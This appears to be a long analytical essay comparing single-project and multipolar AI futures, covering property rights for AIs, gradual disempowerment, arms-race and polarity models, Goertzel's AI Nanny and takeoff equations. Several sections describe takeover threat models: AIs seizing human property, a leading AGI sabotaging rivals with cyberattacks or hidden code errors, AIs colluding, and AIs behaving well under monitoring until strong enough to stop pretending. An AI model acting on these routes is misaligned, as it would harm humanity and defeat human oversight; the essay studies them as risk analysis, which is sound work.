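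In *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson replied that ordinary institutions such as property, contracts and trade already supply most of the gains that Shulman expected from superorganisms. Farmers have long faced starvation if their land produced too little, and more efficient rivals displaced them, without farmers needing to merge into teams. An em could also agree, before being copied, that the copy's life would end when the copy could no longer pay for it. This answers the claim that ems would need to form superorganisms, but it is a weaker answer to the complaint about eviction, since an em might agree to such terms and still resist when the time came.

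Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the objection most directly in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They doubt that several AIs of comparable power would remain separate for long. Even if they did, Yudkowsky and Soares argue, the AIs could agree to respect each other's property without agreeing that most of the Earth belongs to people, who could do little to resist. This would be no more inconsistent than respecting other people's property while not considering a farmer a thief for taking a hen's eggs. Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine a city whose laws give mice most of the property and control of all major decisions. They think anyone could predict that this arrangement would end, though nobody could predict how.

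Hanson had answered the general worry in *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*, the day after his 2009 post. He wrote that everyone else can always gang up on a small group, and that people could do this to retirees today. They don't, because organising it takes a lot of effort, and because a first success would make the next one easier and leave everyone afraid of being next. He had made the same point in 1994, when he wrote that if short people killed all the tall people tonight, blond people might be next week's victims. Retirees also have friends and business partners who would warn them early and help them resist.

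A small calculation shows how strong that fear has to be. Suppose people own a share *s* of all wealth and AIs own the rest. The AIs seize people's property and divide it in proportion to what each already has, so an AI with wealth *w* now has *w*/(1 − *s*). Let *p* be the extra chance that, because of this precedent, the AI later loses everything in the same way. On average the AI comes out ahead only if

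*(1 − p)/(1 − s)* is greater than 1, which means that *p* must be smaller than *s*.

If people own 1% of everything, an AI should leave them alone if it thinks the precedent of seizing their property would add 2 percentage points to its own risk of seizure. If people own half, the added risk would have to be more than 50 percentage points to deter it. This calculation leaves out the cost of organising the seizure and the damage to trade, both of which help protect people. It also suggests that Hanson's protection would be weakest early on, while people still own most things, and that they would then have to rely more on their own strength and on being useful.

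Hanson and his critics therefore disagree about the size of *p*. Yudkowsky and Soares think it is close to zero, since no AI would treat robbing people as a precedent for robbing AIs. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* describes the same danger. If one obvious line divides people from AIs, each AI can expect the others to take the AIs' side, and it has less reason to fear a second round of robbery because the line is a natural place to stop. A society with many kinds of AI, and mixtures of AI and person, would have no such line. For the same reason, Hanson advised in 1994 against confining emulations to separate places, taxing them especially heavily or treating them as property.

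### Rights for AIs as protection for people

Two recent proposals would use the law to keep people and AIs from becoming opposing sides. Salib and Goldstein (2026), a law professor and a philosopher, use formal models to argue that current law puts people and AIs in a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each side does best by permanently disempowering or destroying the other, though the fight would be damaging. They would give AIs the basic private-law rights that corporations already have, including the rights to make contracts and hold property. An AI that could keep what it earned by trading with people would have more to lose from a war.

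Guive Assadi argues for similar rights for AIs but relies less on trade. In AXRP's podcast interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), he explained that Salib and Goldstein envisage AIs that still want to employ people, for example to maintain data centres. In *The case for AI property rights*, Assadi argues that the deterrent would still work even if human labour were worthless and people lived entirely off what they own. His example is Alaska, whose non-federal wealth he puts at about $1 trillion. The other forty-nine states could amend the Constitution to take it, and would easily win a war over it. He thinks they don't mainly because doing so would wreck confidence in property everywhere. He also expects that paying AIs wages would give companies a reason to solve alignment, since only an AI that wanted to repay its training costs would hand over its earnings.

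As evidence, Assadi cites the Bolsheviks, whose attack on private property between 1918 and 1921 ended in economic ruin. But the Bolsheviks threatened nearly every owner, while AIs that seized only what people owned would threaten one class of owners. A closer precedent, which Assadi also discusses, is the removal of the Cherokees from their land under Andrew Jackson. He blames the removal on racism and weak policing, and says it made other tribes distrust American offers and worsened costly wars. That may be right, but the removal did not stop the United States from enforcing contracts and land titles among its own citizens, and its economy grew.

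Assadi's worst case is Tasmania, where the colonists killed or removed the entire native population and there was no authority to negotiate with. He concludes that seizure is most likely if a sharply defined and very powerful society of AIs meets human society suddenly. He considers it less likely if many kinds of AI grow up gradually inside mixed organisations, where their position towards people would be more like Amazon's towards a man selling ice cream on a beach. The man is safe although Amazon is far better organised, but he is also covered by a law that neither of them controls, and it is disputed whether people and AIs would be under such a law.

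### Poland and Belgium

Eighteenth-century Europe had several states of similar strength and no common ruler, so its history can be used to test whether a balance of power protects the weak. Poland was large but had a small army and a parliament that a single member could paralyse. When Russian victories over the Ottoman Empire alarmed Austria in the early 1770s, Frederick II of Prussia promoted a settlement in which Russia, Prussia and Austria would each take part of Poland. They did so in 1772, and Poland lost nearly a third of its territory. The three powers partitioned Poland to preserve the balance among themselves, with each share compensating for the others.

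Poland then tried to become a useful ally. It signed a defensive alliance with Prussia in 1790 and adopted a stronger constitution in 1791. Russia invaded the next year, and Prussia declined to help, then joined Russia in a second partition in 1793. A third, in 1795, removed Poland from the map until 1918. Contemporaries had understood the precedent, and Edmund Burke asked in 1774 where the three powers would dine, now that they had had Poland for breakfast. He was expressing the fear of being next that Hanson describes, but that fear did not stop the three powers from partitioning Poland again.

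Belgium did better. In 1839 the great powers guaranteed its independence and neutrality. When France and Prussia went to war in 1870, Britain signed a treaty with each, promising to help defend Belgium if either violated its neutrality, and neither army entered the country. When Germany invaded in 1914, Britain declared war, and Belgium recovered its independence after four years of occupation.

Poland's neighbours could all gain by dividing it, and nobody outside would fight to stop them. Britain wanted no part of Belgium but feared a strong rival on the opposite coast, so the other powers could not win its consent by offering it a share. People's assets, such as land, power stations and computer chips, would be easy for AIs to divide. For people to keep them, as Belgium kept its independence, at least one strong AI or coalition of AIs would have to badly want to keep them out of rivals'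 hands and refuse to settle for a share.

The weak can sometimes protect themselves by choosing sides, but this depends more on how power is divided than on whether it is balanced. If three AIs each have 33% of the world's power and people have 1%, any two AIs make a majority without people's help. If two AIs have 49.5% each, people's 1% decides which of them wins, so both have reason to seek their support. People would lose this advantage as soon as one AI gained a percentage point from the other.

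### Losing influence lawfully

Hanson's argument gives AIs a reason not to break the law, but people could still be harmed by changes that the law allows. An unsigned commenter on Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, imagined 100 trillion AIs voting to remove oxygen from the atmosphere because it corrodes metal and feeds fires. The AIs might subsidise air for the ten billion people already alive and charge later generations the market price. No AI would have stolen anything or breached a contract. Bayesian Investor raised a less exotic case. Every AI gives off some heat, and enough of them would warm the Earth until biological life suffered, even if each AI dealt with people only by consent.

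Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies, cultures and governments have served people reasonably well partly because they depended on people. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. Elections and laws formally make these institutions responsive, but they rest in part on this power to refuse. As AIs take over the work, that power shrinks even if the formal rules stay the same.

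Suppose a government raises 70 of every 100 units of revenue from people's wages. A general strike would cost it most of its income, so it has to listen to workers. If AI companies come to supply 95 of the 100 and machines do the policing, a strike costs it at most 5. States that live on oil revenue are a rough present-day comparison, and many are not very responsive to citizens. When people lose influence in one area, they also lose it faster in others. Companies that no longer need workers can spend more on influencing politics, and a government that no longer needs voters has less reason to restrain those companies.

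Kulveit and colleagues thought this could end in an irreversible catastrophe even without a sudden leap in capability or a hostile AI. A balance among AIs would not prevent it, since it could happen without any one of them taking control. They argued mainly from history and economics, and their remedies included international coordination, regulation and research into strengthening human influence.

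*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) turns this argument into a flowchart, in which widespread use of AI displaces people from paid work until they cannot afford basic needs. Most of the risk management would then have to come after the AIs were in use, by controlling how they enter society and making sure that people's needs are met. A commenter on Hanson's blog made a similar suggestion, that people should rely on guaranteed air, food and shelter because the owners of everything else could use property law to starve them. The commenter thought that people would need a single government to enforce these guarantees, and someone replied that such a government would be a single point of failure. A protection strong enough to bind every AI may therefore require something close to a singleton.

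*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes the gradual scenarios for assuming that technological progress continues uninterrupted while people lose power. The assumption matters because AI companies depend on customers and on governments that, for now, must answer to voters. If displaced workers stopped buying, or voters forced a government to act, progress might slow and people would have time to recover. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that companies can increasingly sell to one another, and that voters would need to act before governments stop needing them.

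Hanson's and Assadi's picture of people as owners offers another reply. If people own the AI companies, a tax on those companies is a tax on people, and a government funded by that tax still depends on them. This works only if ownership is widespread and owners keep real control. Someone with no assets gains nothing from this arrangement, and a shareholder who cannot follow what a company's AIs are doing receives income but has little control over the company.

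People might also use loyal AIs to warn them of what was happening and to argue for their interests. That would keep them better informed, but it would not remove the pressure of competition. A company or country that kept people in charge of decisions after its rivals had stopped would be at a disadvantage, even if everyone involved understood where the process was leading.

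## The case for a single guarded project

No company can remove the pressure of competition just by behaving well, and supporters of a single guarded project think one company's good behavior can't remove many of the other dangers of AI either. They want one careful group to build AGI first, and some also want its system to keep order among any AIs that come later.

### Getting one system's goals right

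Yudkowsky's case starts from the claim that few possible goals would be good for people. In a 2009 essay, *Value is Fragile*, he imagined minds that had almost every human value but never got bored. They might find the single best experience and fill the future with repetitions of it. Leaving out one value could therefore ruin the result. Suppose good goals have ten parts, builders have an independent 80% chance of getting each part right, and any error ruins the result. They would then have about an 11% chance of success (0.8^10).

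On those numbers, a second AGI built by the same methods would also have an 89% chance of having bad goals. Goertzel replies that nobody proposes to pick a mind at random, which amounts to saying that 80% is too low an estimate of the builders' chance of getting each part right. At 99%, they would succeed about nine times in ten.

In a 2008 chapter on AI and global risk, Yudkowsky also compared plans by how many people have to cooperate. A plan that needs everyone fails if one group refuses, and one that needs most people may take decades to gain their support. Friendly AI appealed to him because one group with enough talent and money might manage it alone. If that group's AI could outgrow any later AI, it could protect people from AIs that other groups built carelessly.

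Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject using several AIs as a substitute for making one safe. In *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?*, published online with their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that people who can't get one AI to do good work are unlikely to succeed by adding more, and that the extra AIs mostly make it harder to see where the arrangement would fail. An AI that monitors another must be clever enough to see through its tricks, but a monitor that clever might itself betray people. Even if it reports cheating, people still don't know how to build an AI that wouldn't cheat. Yudkowsky and Soares also expect that AIs capable enough to matter would side with one another.

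Catching a trick can take less ability than inventing it, which weakens the dilemma about monitors. A simple program can detect that an AI has copied a large file to an unknown address, even if the program can't tell why. A report of cheating is also useful if people respond by switching the AI off and building no more like it. But monitoring helps less against an AI that behaves well until it is strong enough to stop pretending, since the monitor would have nothing to report before then.

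### What Bostrom thought a single authority could do

Bostrom's reasons for taking a singleton seriously, such as its ability to prevent arms races, would apply even if it were easy to give AIs the right goals.

Suppose two equally able projects are racing to build the first AGI. Each can test its system thoroughly, which leaves a 10% risk of disaster, or skip the tests, which leaves a 40% risk but puts it ahead of a rival that tests. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of finishing first. A safe win scores 1, and a rival's win or a disaster scores 0.

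| | Rival tests | Rival skips |
|---|---|---|
| **Project tests** | 0.45 | 0 |
| **Project skips** | 0.60 | 0.30 |

Skipping tests is better for each project whatever its rival does, so both skip them and the risk of disaster is 40%. A lone project would test because it has no rival to beat, and the risk would be 10%.

The result depends on how much each project minds losing. If both valued a safe win by the other at more than a third of a safe win of their own, neither would gain by being the first to skip safety precautions. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman analysed a fuller model and found that more teams and more enmity between them can increase the danger, and that the danger also grows when the teams know more about one another's progress.

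Bostrom's second reason was that competition might gradually eliminate AIs that spend effort on anything besides competing, and a singleton could limit that competition. But he did not want the winner to be simply whoever finished first. In *Superintelligence* he urged projects to collaborate, and proposed that people develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals.

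Inoue's 2026 workshop paper *Governance Forms in the Age of Superintelligence* compares these futures using Aristotle's classification of governments, which sorts them by how many people rule and whether they rule for the common good. Under this scheme, a singleton is a philosopher king if its makers align it and a tyrant if they fail. A few competing AIs would probably form an oligarchy, since competition pushes each to serve itself. Inoue thinks they could serve the common good only with treaties stronger than those on nuclear weapons, and considers this highly improbable.

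Inoue's account supports Bostrom's view of rivalry but understates how hard it is to get a good singleton. Aligning an AI with its makers does not produce one if the makers are bad rulers. If a dictator's engineers built a superintelligence that did exactly what he wanted, they would have solved the technical problem, but the result would still be a tyranny.

### Goertzel's AI Nanny

In September 2011, a few months before he and Pitt recommended a community of AGIs, Goertzel proposed a singleton himself. *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (Goertzel, 2011) suggested building one AI to hold back dangerous technology while people worked out how to handle the Singularity, the runaway advance that many futurists expected superhuman AI to cause. *Should humanity build a global AI nanny to delay the singularity* (Goertzel, 2012) presented the idea to philosophers as one plausible reason the Singularity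 might not arrive for centuries.

The Nanny would be about as far above people in intelligence as people are above apes, which he called mildly superhuman. It would have access to worldwide surveillance and control a huge force of robots. Its built-in goals would include ending disease and scarcity and preventing any technology that threatened its work. It would have strong inhibitions against changing those goals, raising its own intelligence quickly, or doing anything that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew beforehand. It would have to hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years, a number he admitted was somewhat arbitrary.

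He argued that nobody could halt technology, that it was letting ever smaller groups do ever greater damage, and that people were losing the ability to watch for this. He also thought a Nanny would be much easier to build than Yudkowsky's Friendly AI, because it would not rewrite itself much. He called Yudkowsky's plan a daydream, since nobody had any idea how to carry it out. He expected that a Nanny without rivals would not have the drives Omohundro described.

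According to LessWrong's *Nanny AI*, the Institute's Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon suggested that making a Nanny safe would require solving most, if not all, of the problems in making a Friendly AI. Goertzel has a fair answer on self-improvement, since a system that hardly changes itself doesn't need a proof that its goals will survive great changes. But Muehlhauser and Salamon are more convincing about the goals, because the Nanny would still have to judge what most people would oppose and which technologies were threats while controlling the world.

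Goertzel agreed that he could not specify the Nanny's goals precisely. He proposed adding a goal to stay open to suggestions that it had misread the others, and accepted that it might misread that one too. One objection was that someone might notice a fatal flaw after the Nanny was running, when nobody could undo it. His whole reply was "Oops." He said he disliked the idea of the Nanny and compared it to government, which he also found offensive and necessary.

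### What numbers add

In a draft paper on what they call the polarity problem, Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Simon Goldstein compare having one superintelligence with having many. They suppose that each new AGI has a 10% chance of being aligned. The choice is then between a single superintelligence with a 10% chance of being aligned and a large population of systems, about a tenth of which are aligned. They tentatively prefer the population.

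With ten AGIs that succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least *k* are aligned is the sum, for *j* from *k* to 10, of

*C(10, j) p^j (1 − p)^(10 − j)*,

where *p* is each AGI's chance of being aligned and *C(10, j)* is the number of ways to choose *j* of the ten.

| Chance that each AGI is aligned | At least one of ten aligned | Six or more of ten aligned |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | 0.015% |
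| 50% | 99.9% | 38% |
| 70% | over 99.9% | 85% |
| 90% | over 99.9% | 99.8% |

If people are safe only when most AGIs are aligned, ten AGIs are better than one when *p* is above about 58%, and worse when it is below. At 90%, having ten cuts the risk of a bad outcome from one in ten to about one in six hundred. At 10%, it cuts the chance of a good outcome from one in ten to almost zero. This supports Yudkowsky's view that alignment has to come first, but it also suggests that a community of AGIs would be worth having once alignment is achieved.

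The figures assume independent failures, which is unlikely for systems built by similar methods. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the methods everyone uses are sound. Each AGI is 90% likely to be aligned if they are sound and 10% likely if they are not. A single AGI then has a 34% chance of being aligned (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1), and the chance that at least six of ten are aligned is about 30%. Adding nine AGIs hardly changes the result, because it depends mostly on whether the shared methods are sound.

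Ten may also be a realistic number of distinct AIs. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now forecasts AI, told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that one to five companies might each run a million copies of their one to three smartest AIs. He said that would leave about ten minds deciding almost everything, however many copies were running.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think that a critical mass of aligned AGIs could speak up for people even without a majority, and that people might keep some influence as junior partners in a coalition, as small states do. If *q* is the chance that people survive with only a tenth of the AGIs on their side, the population is safer than the single AGI whenever *q* is more than 10%. Yudkowsky, who expects the other nine-tenths to agree among themselves and take everything, would put *q* close to zero. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein worry instead that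 AGIs in a long war might destroy people as bystanders, and they accept that if such a war were likely enough, gambling once on a single AGI could be safer.

The majority must also be able to contain the rest. Beren Millidge, in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026), notes that this depends on the balance between attack and defence. If defence is at least as easy as attack, well-behaved AIs can contain a rogue much as societies contain criminals. If attack is far easier, one rogue can do immense damage, so all ten AGIs need to be aligned. Even if each has a 90% chance of being aligned, the chance that all ten are is 0.9^10, or about 35%, against 90% for a single AGI. A single project is therefore much safer if attack is far easier than defence.

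### One attempt

A world that depends on one system has no other to fall back on if that system goes wrong. Millidge thinks this is the great weakness of the plan, because people have almost never solved a hard problem without learning from failures along the way. He doubts that alignment researchers in 2015 could have designed a method to align GPT-4 without seeing it or any of its predecessors. It took developers several years of trial and error on earlier models to find methods that worked reasonably well. With many AIs of similar power, a flawed first AGI would matter less, since better ones would soon replace it.

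A single project could also learn from weaker versions of its own system, so it would not be limited to one attempt at everything. But it could not learn from the failure of a system already strong enough to take control. A community could learn from such a failure only if its other members were able to stop that system.

A closed project would also get less help in finding its mistakes. Goertzel and Pitt cite the open-source programmers' maxim that with enough people looking, every bug is easy for someone to find. They argue that outside theorists can't point out specific flaws in a design they have never seen. That is a good argument for outside review, but outside review does not require several AGIs, because a single project could publish its safety work and keep its code private.

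### Reasons to strike first

The Foresight group had warned that a government might attack a rival that it expected to build a dominant AGI. In November 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to build AGI. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued against a race to build AGI in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They expected rivals to sabotage any state's bid for dominance, first with cyberattacks and perhaps eventually with strikes on data centres. They called this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction and thought it could deter such bids, much as the threat of retaliation deters nuclear attack.

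The rival could have reason to sabotage the project even if it doubted that the project would work. Suppose a government values its independence at 100 and expects sabotage, including any retaliation, to do it 5 units of harm. If sabotage would certainly stop the project, the government gains from it whenever it thinks the project has more than a 5% chance of ending its independence. Splitting a national effort among several companies would not reassure the rival much, since any of them might succeed. An international project would reassure it if it were a full member and believed it would share in the results.

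An AGI might have the same incentive. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assume that the first capable AGI will try to disable its potential rivals, and that the second will prepare a defence. Let *L* be how far the second lags behind the first, *A* the time needed to mount an attack, and *D* the time needed to mount a defence. The first AGI prevails if

*A < L + D*.

Assuming both AGIs take the same time to become capable, that time doesn't affect which one wins. If the second is 60 days behind the first, and an attack takes 6 days and a defence 3, the first almost certainly wins. If the second is 15 days behind and an attack takes 30 days, the defence is ready in time.

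The lag between the first AGI project and the second is the factor policy can most easily change. More projects usually shorten it, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, who think several AGIs are safer than one, would want more of them. Merging every project into one would lengthen the lag and make a single winner more likely. Anyone who trusts the merged project would see this as an advantage, and Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein point out that such a reader can reverse the recommendations they make.

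### Who controls the project

A guarded project has to be safe from its own members as well as from outsiders. Goertzel and Pitt thought no elite group could be confident of this, because someone might subvert its leaders or take it over by force, or a member might defect for money or power. Goertzel knew that the builders of his Nanny could secretly program it to obey only them. He preferred an open, international and democratic process, and suggested that fear would restrain the builders, since others who suspected a secret password might capture and torture them for it. The threat of torture is a poor safeguard, because anyone who wants the password also has a reason to seize the builders.

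Theft may already be hard to prevent. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that security experts at major AI companies assume China's government has already penetrated them and could take whatever it really wanted. A single project would be a more valuable target than any of these companies, though a national army might protect it. If someone stole its work, the world could end up with two projects, one of them without the safeguards that justified the first.

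*Could a company overpower nations*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a danger from the owners of AI. A company might sell its AI to the US government but train it to follow the chief executive's orders, which would be like staffing the government with foreign double agents. Or it might keep its best AI to itself and use it to develop weapons that threaten the US military. Keeping several companies at the same level would guard against this, but the post acknowledges that doing so conflicts with efforts to prevent a takeover by the AIs themselves.

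### One project, several or none

Someone who mainly fears misaligned AI has reason to want fewer projects, since each is another chance of failure and the race between them discourages testing, while someone who mainly fears that a few people will seize power has reason to want more. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson weighed these concerns for the United States and its allies in *Should there be just one Western AGI project?* (2024). They thought that merging Western projects would end the race among them but might speed up the race with China, and they were unsure whether one project would be easier to protect from theft. They leaned against merging, mainly because it would concentrate power.

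Yudkowsky no longer argues for building first. 80,000 Hours' *If someone builds it, does everyone die?* (2026) recounts that he and Soares spent decades on research, came to believe their work would be too little and too late, and turned to warning the public. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that if people rush into building smarter-than-human AI, it will most likely use up the Earth for its own ends and kill everyone. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky calls for a global treaty restricting the specialised hardware used to train and run the most advanced AIs, arguing that stopping one company or one country's data centres would not change the overall course.

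He has therefore moved from a plan that one group could carry out to one that needs nearly every powerful government to cooperate. The treaty would still rely on central authority, since some body would have to be able to stop any state or company that broke it. On this one subject, that body would have much the same power as Bostrom's singleton, but people would run it and use that power to prevent AGI.

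Goertzel and Pitt argued in 2012 that a ban of this kind would fail. Some countries would continue AI research for the economic benefits, and other governments would struggle to detect it because it has no visible equivalent of a nuclear test. A ban that some states broke in secret could leave AGI to the builders who cared least about safety. Yudkowsky's treaty partly addresses this by targeting chips, which inspectors can count, instead of research, which they mostly can't see. It would protect people only as long as building AGI required large numbers of those chips.

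## Whether one system could outgrow all the others

If AGI needs huge numbers of chips, one project might stay ahead just by owning the most. In his 2008 debate with Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky worried more about a project with ordinary resources, whose AI might become good at improving itself and pull far ahead before anyone could copy it. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their posts, and "foom" in the title means this kind of very fast rise.

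### The debate of 2008

Hanson opened with an imaginary company called UberTool. Tools help people make other tools, and occasionally a set of tools improves together unusually fast, which Hanson called a storm of mutual improvement. Most storms soon run out, and he counted no more than three in human history that had substantially changed how fast the world economy grew. UberTool plans to start its own storm, keep the main results secret, and use them to make its toolmakers more productive until its costs are so low that it can dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance.

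The nearest real case Hanson knew was the computer scientist Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. By 1968 the team could show a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco a working mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Yet these tools never seemed to make the team radically productive, even at improving its tools. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson doubted that Engelbart would have done much better even if he had seen modern software. He wrote that good tools need "thousands of small insights" as well as a few key ones, and that these usually come from a large community of people who build and use the tools.

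Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's project lacked "recursivity", by which he meant the speed at which a competitor's output becomes part of its own resources or design. He thought this explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart's team had not. A mouse helps a programmer edit text faster, but the programmer's brain, which has the ideas, stays the same. An AI that redesigned itself would improve the part that has the ideas, so one good idea could lead to many more inside a single project, without any community.

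The two also discussed what decides how far the best competitor gets ahead of the rest. Leads are larger when quality depends on a few crucial choices, when one win helps with the next, or when whoever arrives first can easily seize something valuable and defend it. They are smaller when competitors learn one another's methods, follow common standards or buy parts from one another. A company that invents a better lawnmower gearbox can't keep it secret for long, because a rival can buy the mower and take it apart.

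Hanson observed that our form of life seems to have eliminated every other form on Earth, while farming and industry led to much less inequality among competitors. He attributed this mainly to information leaking more easily, which he found encouraging. Yudkowsky agreed with Hanson's list but added that computing power does not spread the way a design does. Any number of AIs can use the same good design, but an AI that takes over poorly defended computers can stop other AIs from using them.

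Leaks help rivals keep up only if they happen quickly compared with the leader's progress. A six-month delay before rivals learn of a discovery gives its owner little advantage when each discovery takes years to exploit, but a large one if the owner's AI can make ten more discoveries in that time.

### How a lead grows or shrinks

A simple equation makes this more exact. Let *C* be an AI's capability, and suppose that it grows at the rate

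*dC/dt = kC^a*,

where *k* sets the overall speed and *a* measures how much an AI's present capability speeds up its further progress. If *a* is 0, a more capable AI improves no faster than a less capable one. If *a* is 1, doubling capability doubles the rate of progress, so capability doubles at regular intervals, like the value of Yudkowsky's bond when the owner reinvests the interest. If *a* is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before.

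Suppose two AIs follow the same path, but one starts a year earlier. The table gives the leader's capability divided by the follower's.

| Years since the follower started | a = ½ | a = 1 | a = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 1.4 | 2 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 1.2 | 2 | 11 |

The column for *a* = ½ uses *C = t²*, where *t* is the time since the start. The leader's proportional advantage shrinks towards zero, as it does whenever *a* is below 1, but the absolute gap still widens from 3 units to 21. In the column for *a* = 1, capability doubles every year and the leader is always twice as capable.

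In the column for *a* = 2, which uses *C = 1/(11.1 − t)*, the ratio grows without limit. The leader is only about 20% ahead after five years but eleven times ahead after ten, and its capability would become infinite five weeks later. No real system's capability can become infinite, so this means only that growth would keep speeding up until something the equation ignores, such as electricity, ran short. Someone who measured only the gap between the two AIs would get very little warning.

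When *a* is 1, the leader's advantage depends on the ratio of its lead to the time capability takes to double. If the lead is *L* weeks and capability doubles every *d* weeks, the leader is 2^(*L*/*d*) times as capable as the follower. With a 16-week lead, that is a factor of 2 if capability doubles every 16 weeks, 4 if it doubles every 8, and 256 if it doubles every 2.

If allies can add their power together, *n* equal rivals match the leader when the leader is *n* times as powerful as each of them. Four AGIs that are each 16 weeks behind could therefore contain the leader as long as capability takes at least 8 weeks to double. If it doubled every 2 weeks, the four would need 252 more allies.

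The rivals also have to be close behind the leader. Suppose capability doubles every 16 weeks, and each AGI is 16 weeks behind the one ahead of it. The followers then have half, a quarter, an eighth and so on of the leader's capability. However many there are, their total never quite reaches the leader's.

### What the equation leaves out

When AGIs cooperate, their computing power and robots more or less add up, but their cleverness may not. In 1999 Garry Kasparov won a chess game against more than fifty thousand people, who voted on each move over the internet.

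The equation also assumes a fixed lead, which theft would change. A follower that stole the leader's design could catch up almost at once. If the leader stole computing power, it would grow faster without discovering anything.

A leader could also widen its lead through sabotage, gaining a month if it stopped its rivals' work for a month. If attack is much easier than defence, it may be able to defeat its rivals without being stronger than all of them together. For example, four rivals with half the leader's capability each have twice its capability in total, but if the leader disables three before they can respond, the remaining one has only half the leader's capability.

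Allies may also fail to act in time. Waiting weakens them relative to the leader when *a* is above 1, but not when *a* is 1 and everyone keeps growing. In the *a* = 2 column of the table, matching the leader takes two rivals after five years and eleven after ten. The hard takeoff that Goertzel and Pitt conceded a community could not stop is an extreme case of this.

### Millidge's conditions for a singleton

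In his January 2026 essay, Beren Millidge took the position of an AI that wants to become a singleton and asked what would help it. It would need a large lead over its rivals, strong returns on self-improvement, and a large gain from each round of improvement. Each doubling of its capability would have to take much less time than its rivals needed to catch up. It would also have to turn its capability into control of the world before its rivals had improved themselves in the same way.

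Millidge doubted that the rounds would be short enough. He thought Yudkowsky's early theory put the doubling time at seconds to hours because Yudkowsky assumed an AGI would think at about the speed of a computer processor, which takes billions of steps a second. Present AIs produce at most a few thousand tokens, or fragments of words, a second. He thought training a new one took three to six months, so a project with a four-month lead would finish about one round before its rivals began theirs.

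He expected the quickest route to control to be a cyberattack on the other laboratories. The leader could delete their models or slip small, hard-to-find errors into their code. A biological weapon against their staff might take weeks or months to prepare, and the defenders would have AIs nearly as good as the attacker's. He thought winning political power, or earning enough money to buy up all the computing power, would take too long in a race where the leader was a few months ahead. The gap between the leading companies does look small from outside. In March 2026, Stanford HAI (2026), a university institute that tracks AI, found the best models of four companies within 25 points of one another on a popular rating scale.

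Millidge also saw signs of diminishing returns, meaning that *a* in the equation is below 1. Developers have to double training resources for each further fixed reduction in a model's errors. Algorithms have improved by a roughly steady percentage a year while the number of people working on AI has grown quickly, so steady progress seems to take ever more effort. Chips and power stations also take people months or years to build, even if a very capable AI orders them.

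Millidge cited Moore's law, the doubling of the number of components on a chip at regular intervals, as evidence against his own conclusion, because he thought it had continued without exponential growth in the industry's workforce. But the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that keeping up Moore's law took about eighteen times as many researchers by the 2010s as in the early 1970s, so the example supports his conclusion. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites their work as evidence of diminishing returns across industries from farming to semiconductors.

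His other, more serious reservation is that an AI might learn new skills while it works, as people do, or improve the ordinary software around its trained network. Neither would require training a successor, so the rounds could be far shorter than three months.

Even without a sudden breakthrough, a system that grew a little faster than the others would eventually overwhelm them unless they combined against it. Millidge compared this to strategy games such as Civilization, in which a larger empire has more land, which supports more science and more soldiers, which win more land. Expanding this way works well against the computer, but human players notice and combine against the leader. He wrote that games between people usually settle into two large, balanced alliances. He expected AGIs that emerged at about the same time to behave similarly, because the leader could beat any one of them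 but not several together, and he thought this balance could last unless growth was extremely fast.

The comparison has weaknesses that Millidge partly acknowledged. Players can communicate instantly, and most care only about winning. Real AGIs might prefer to stop competing and divide everything in proportion to their strength. That would prevent a singleton, but people would get only the share that the AGIs thought human strength deserved.

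His argument also complicates safety work, because defences that stop a misaligned AGI from attacking its rivals would equally stop an aligned AGI from disabling misaligned ones. It gives someone who expects a singleton to be bad a reason to race even without hope of winning, because finishing a closer second would leave the winner less time to take control.

### How much AI research AIs now do

In 2008 nobody could measure how much an AI contributed to building the next one, but by 2026 the laboratories were publishing figures. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, rated Claude as "leading" 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. The share had been under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

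OpenAI announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still set the priorities. In a chart from its report, reproduced by Simon Willison (2026), the median OpenAI researcher's daily spending on AI rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August.

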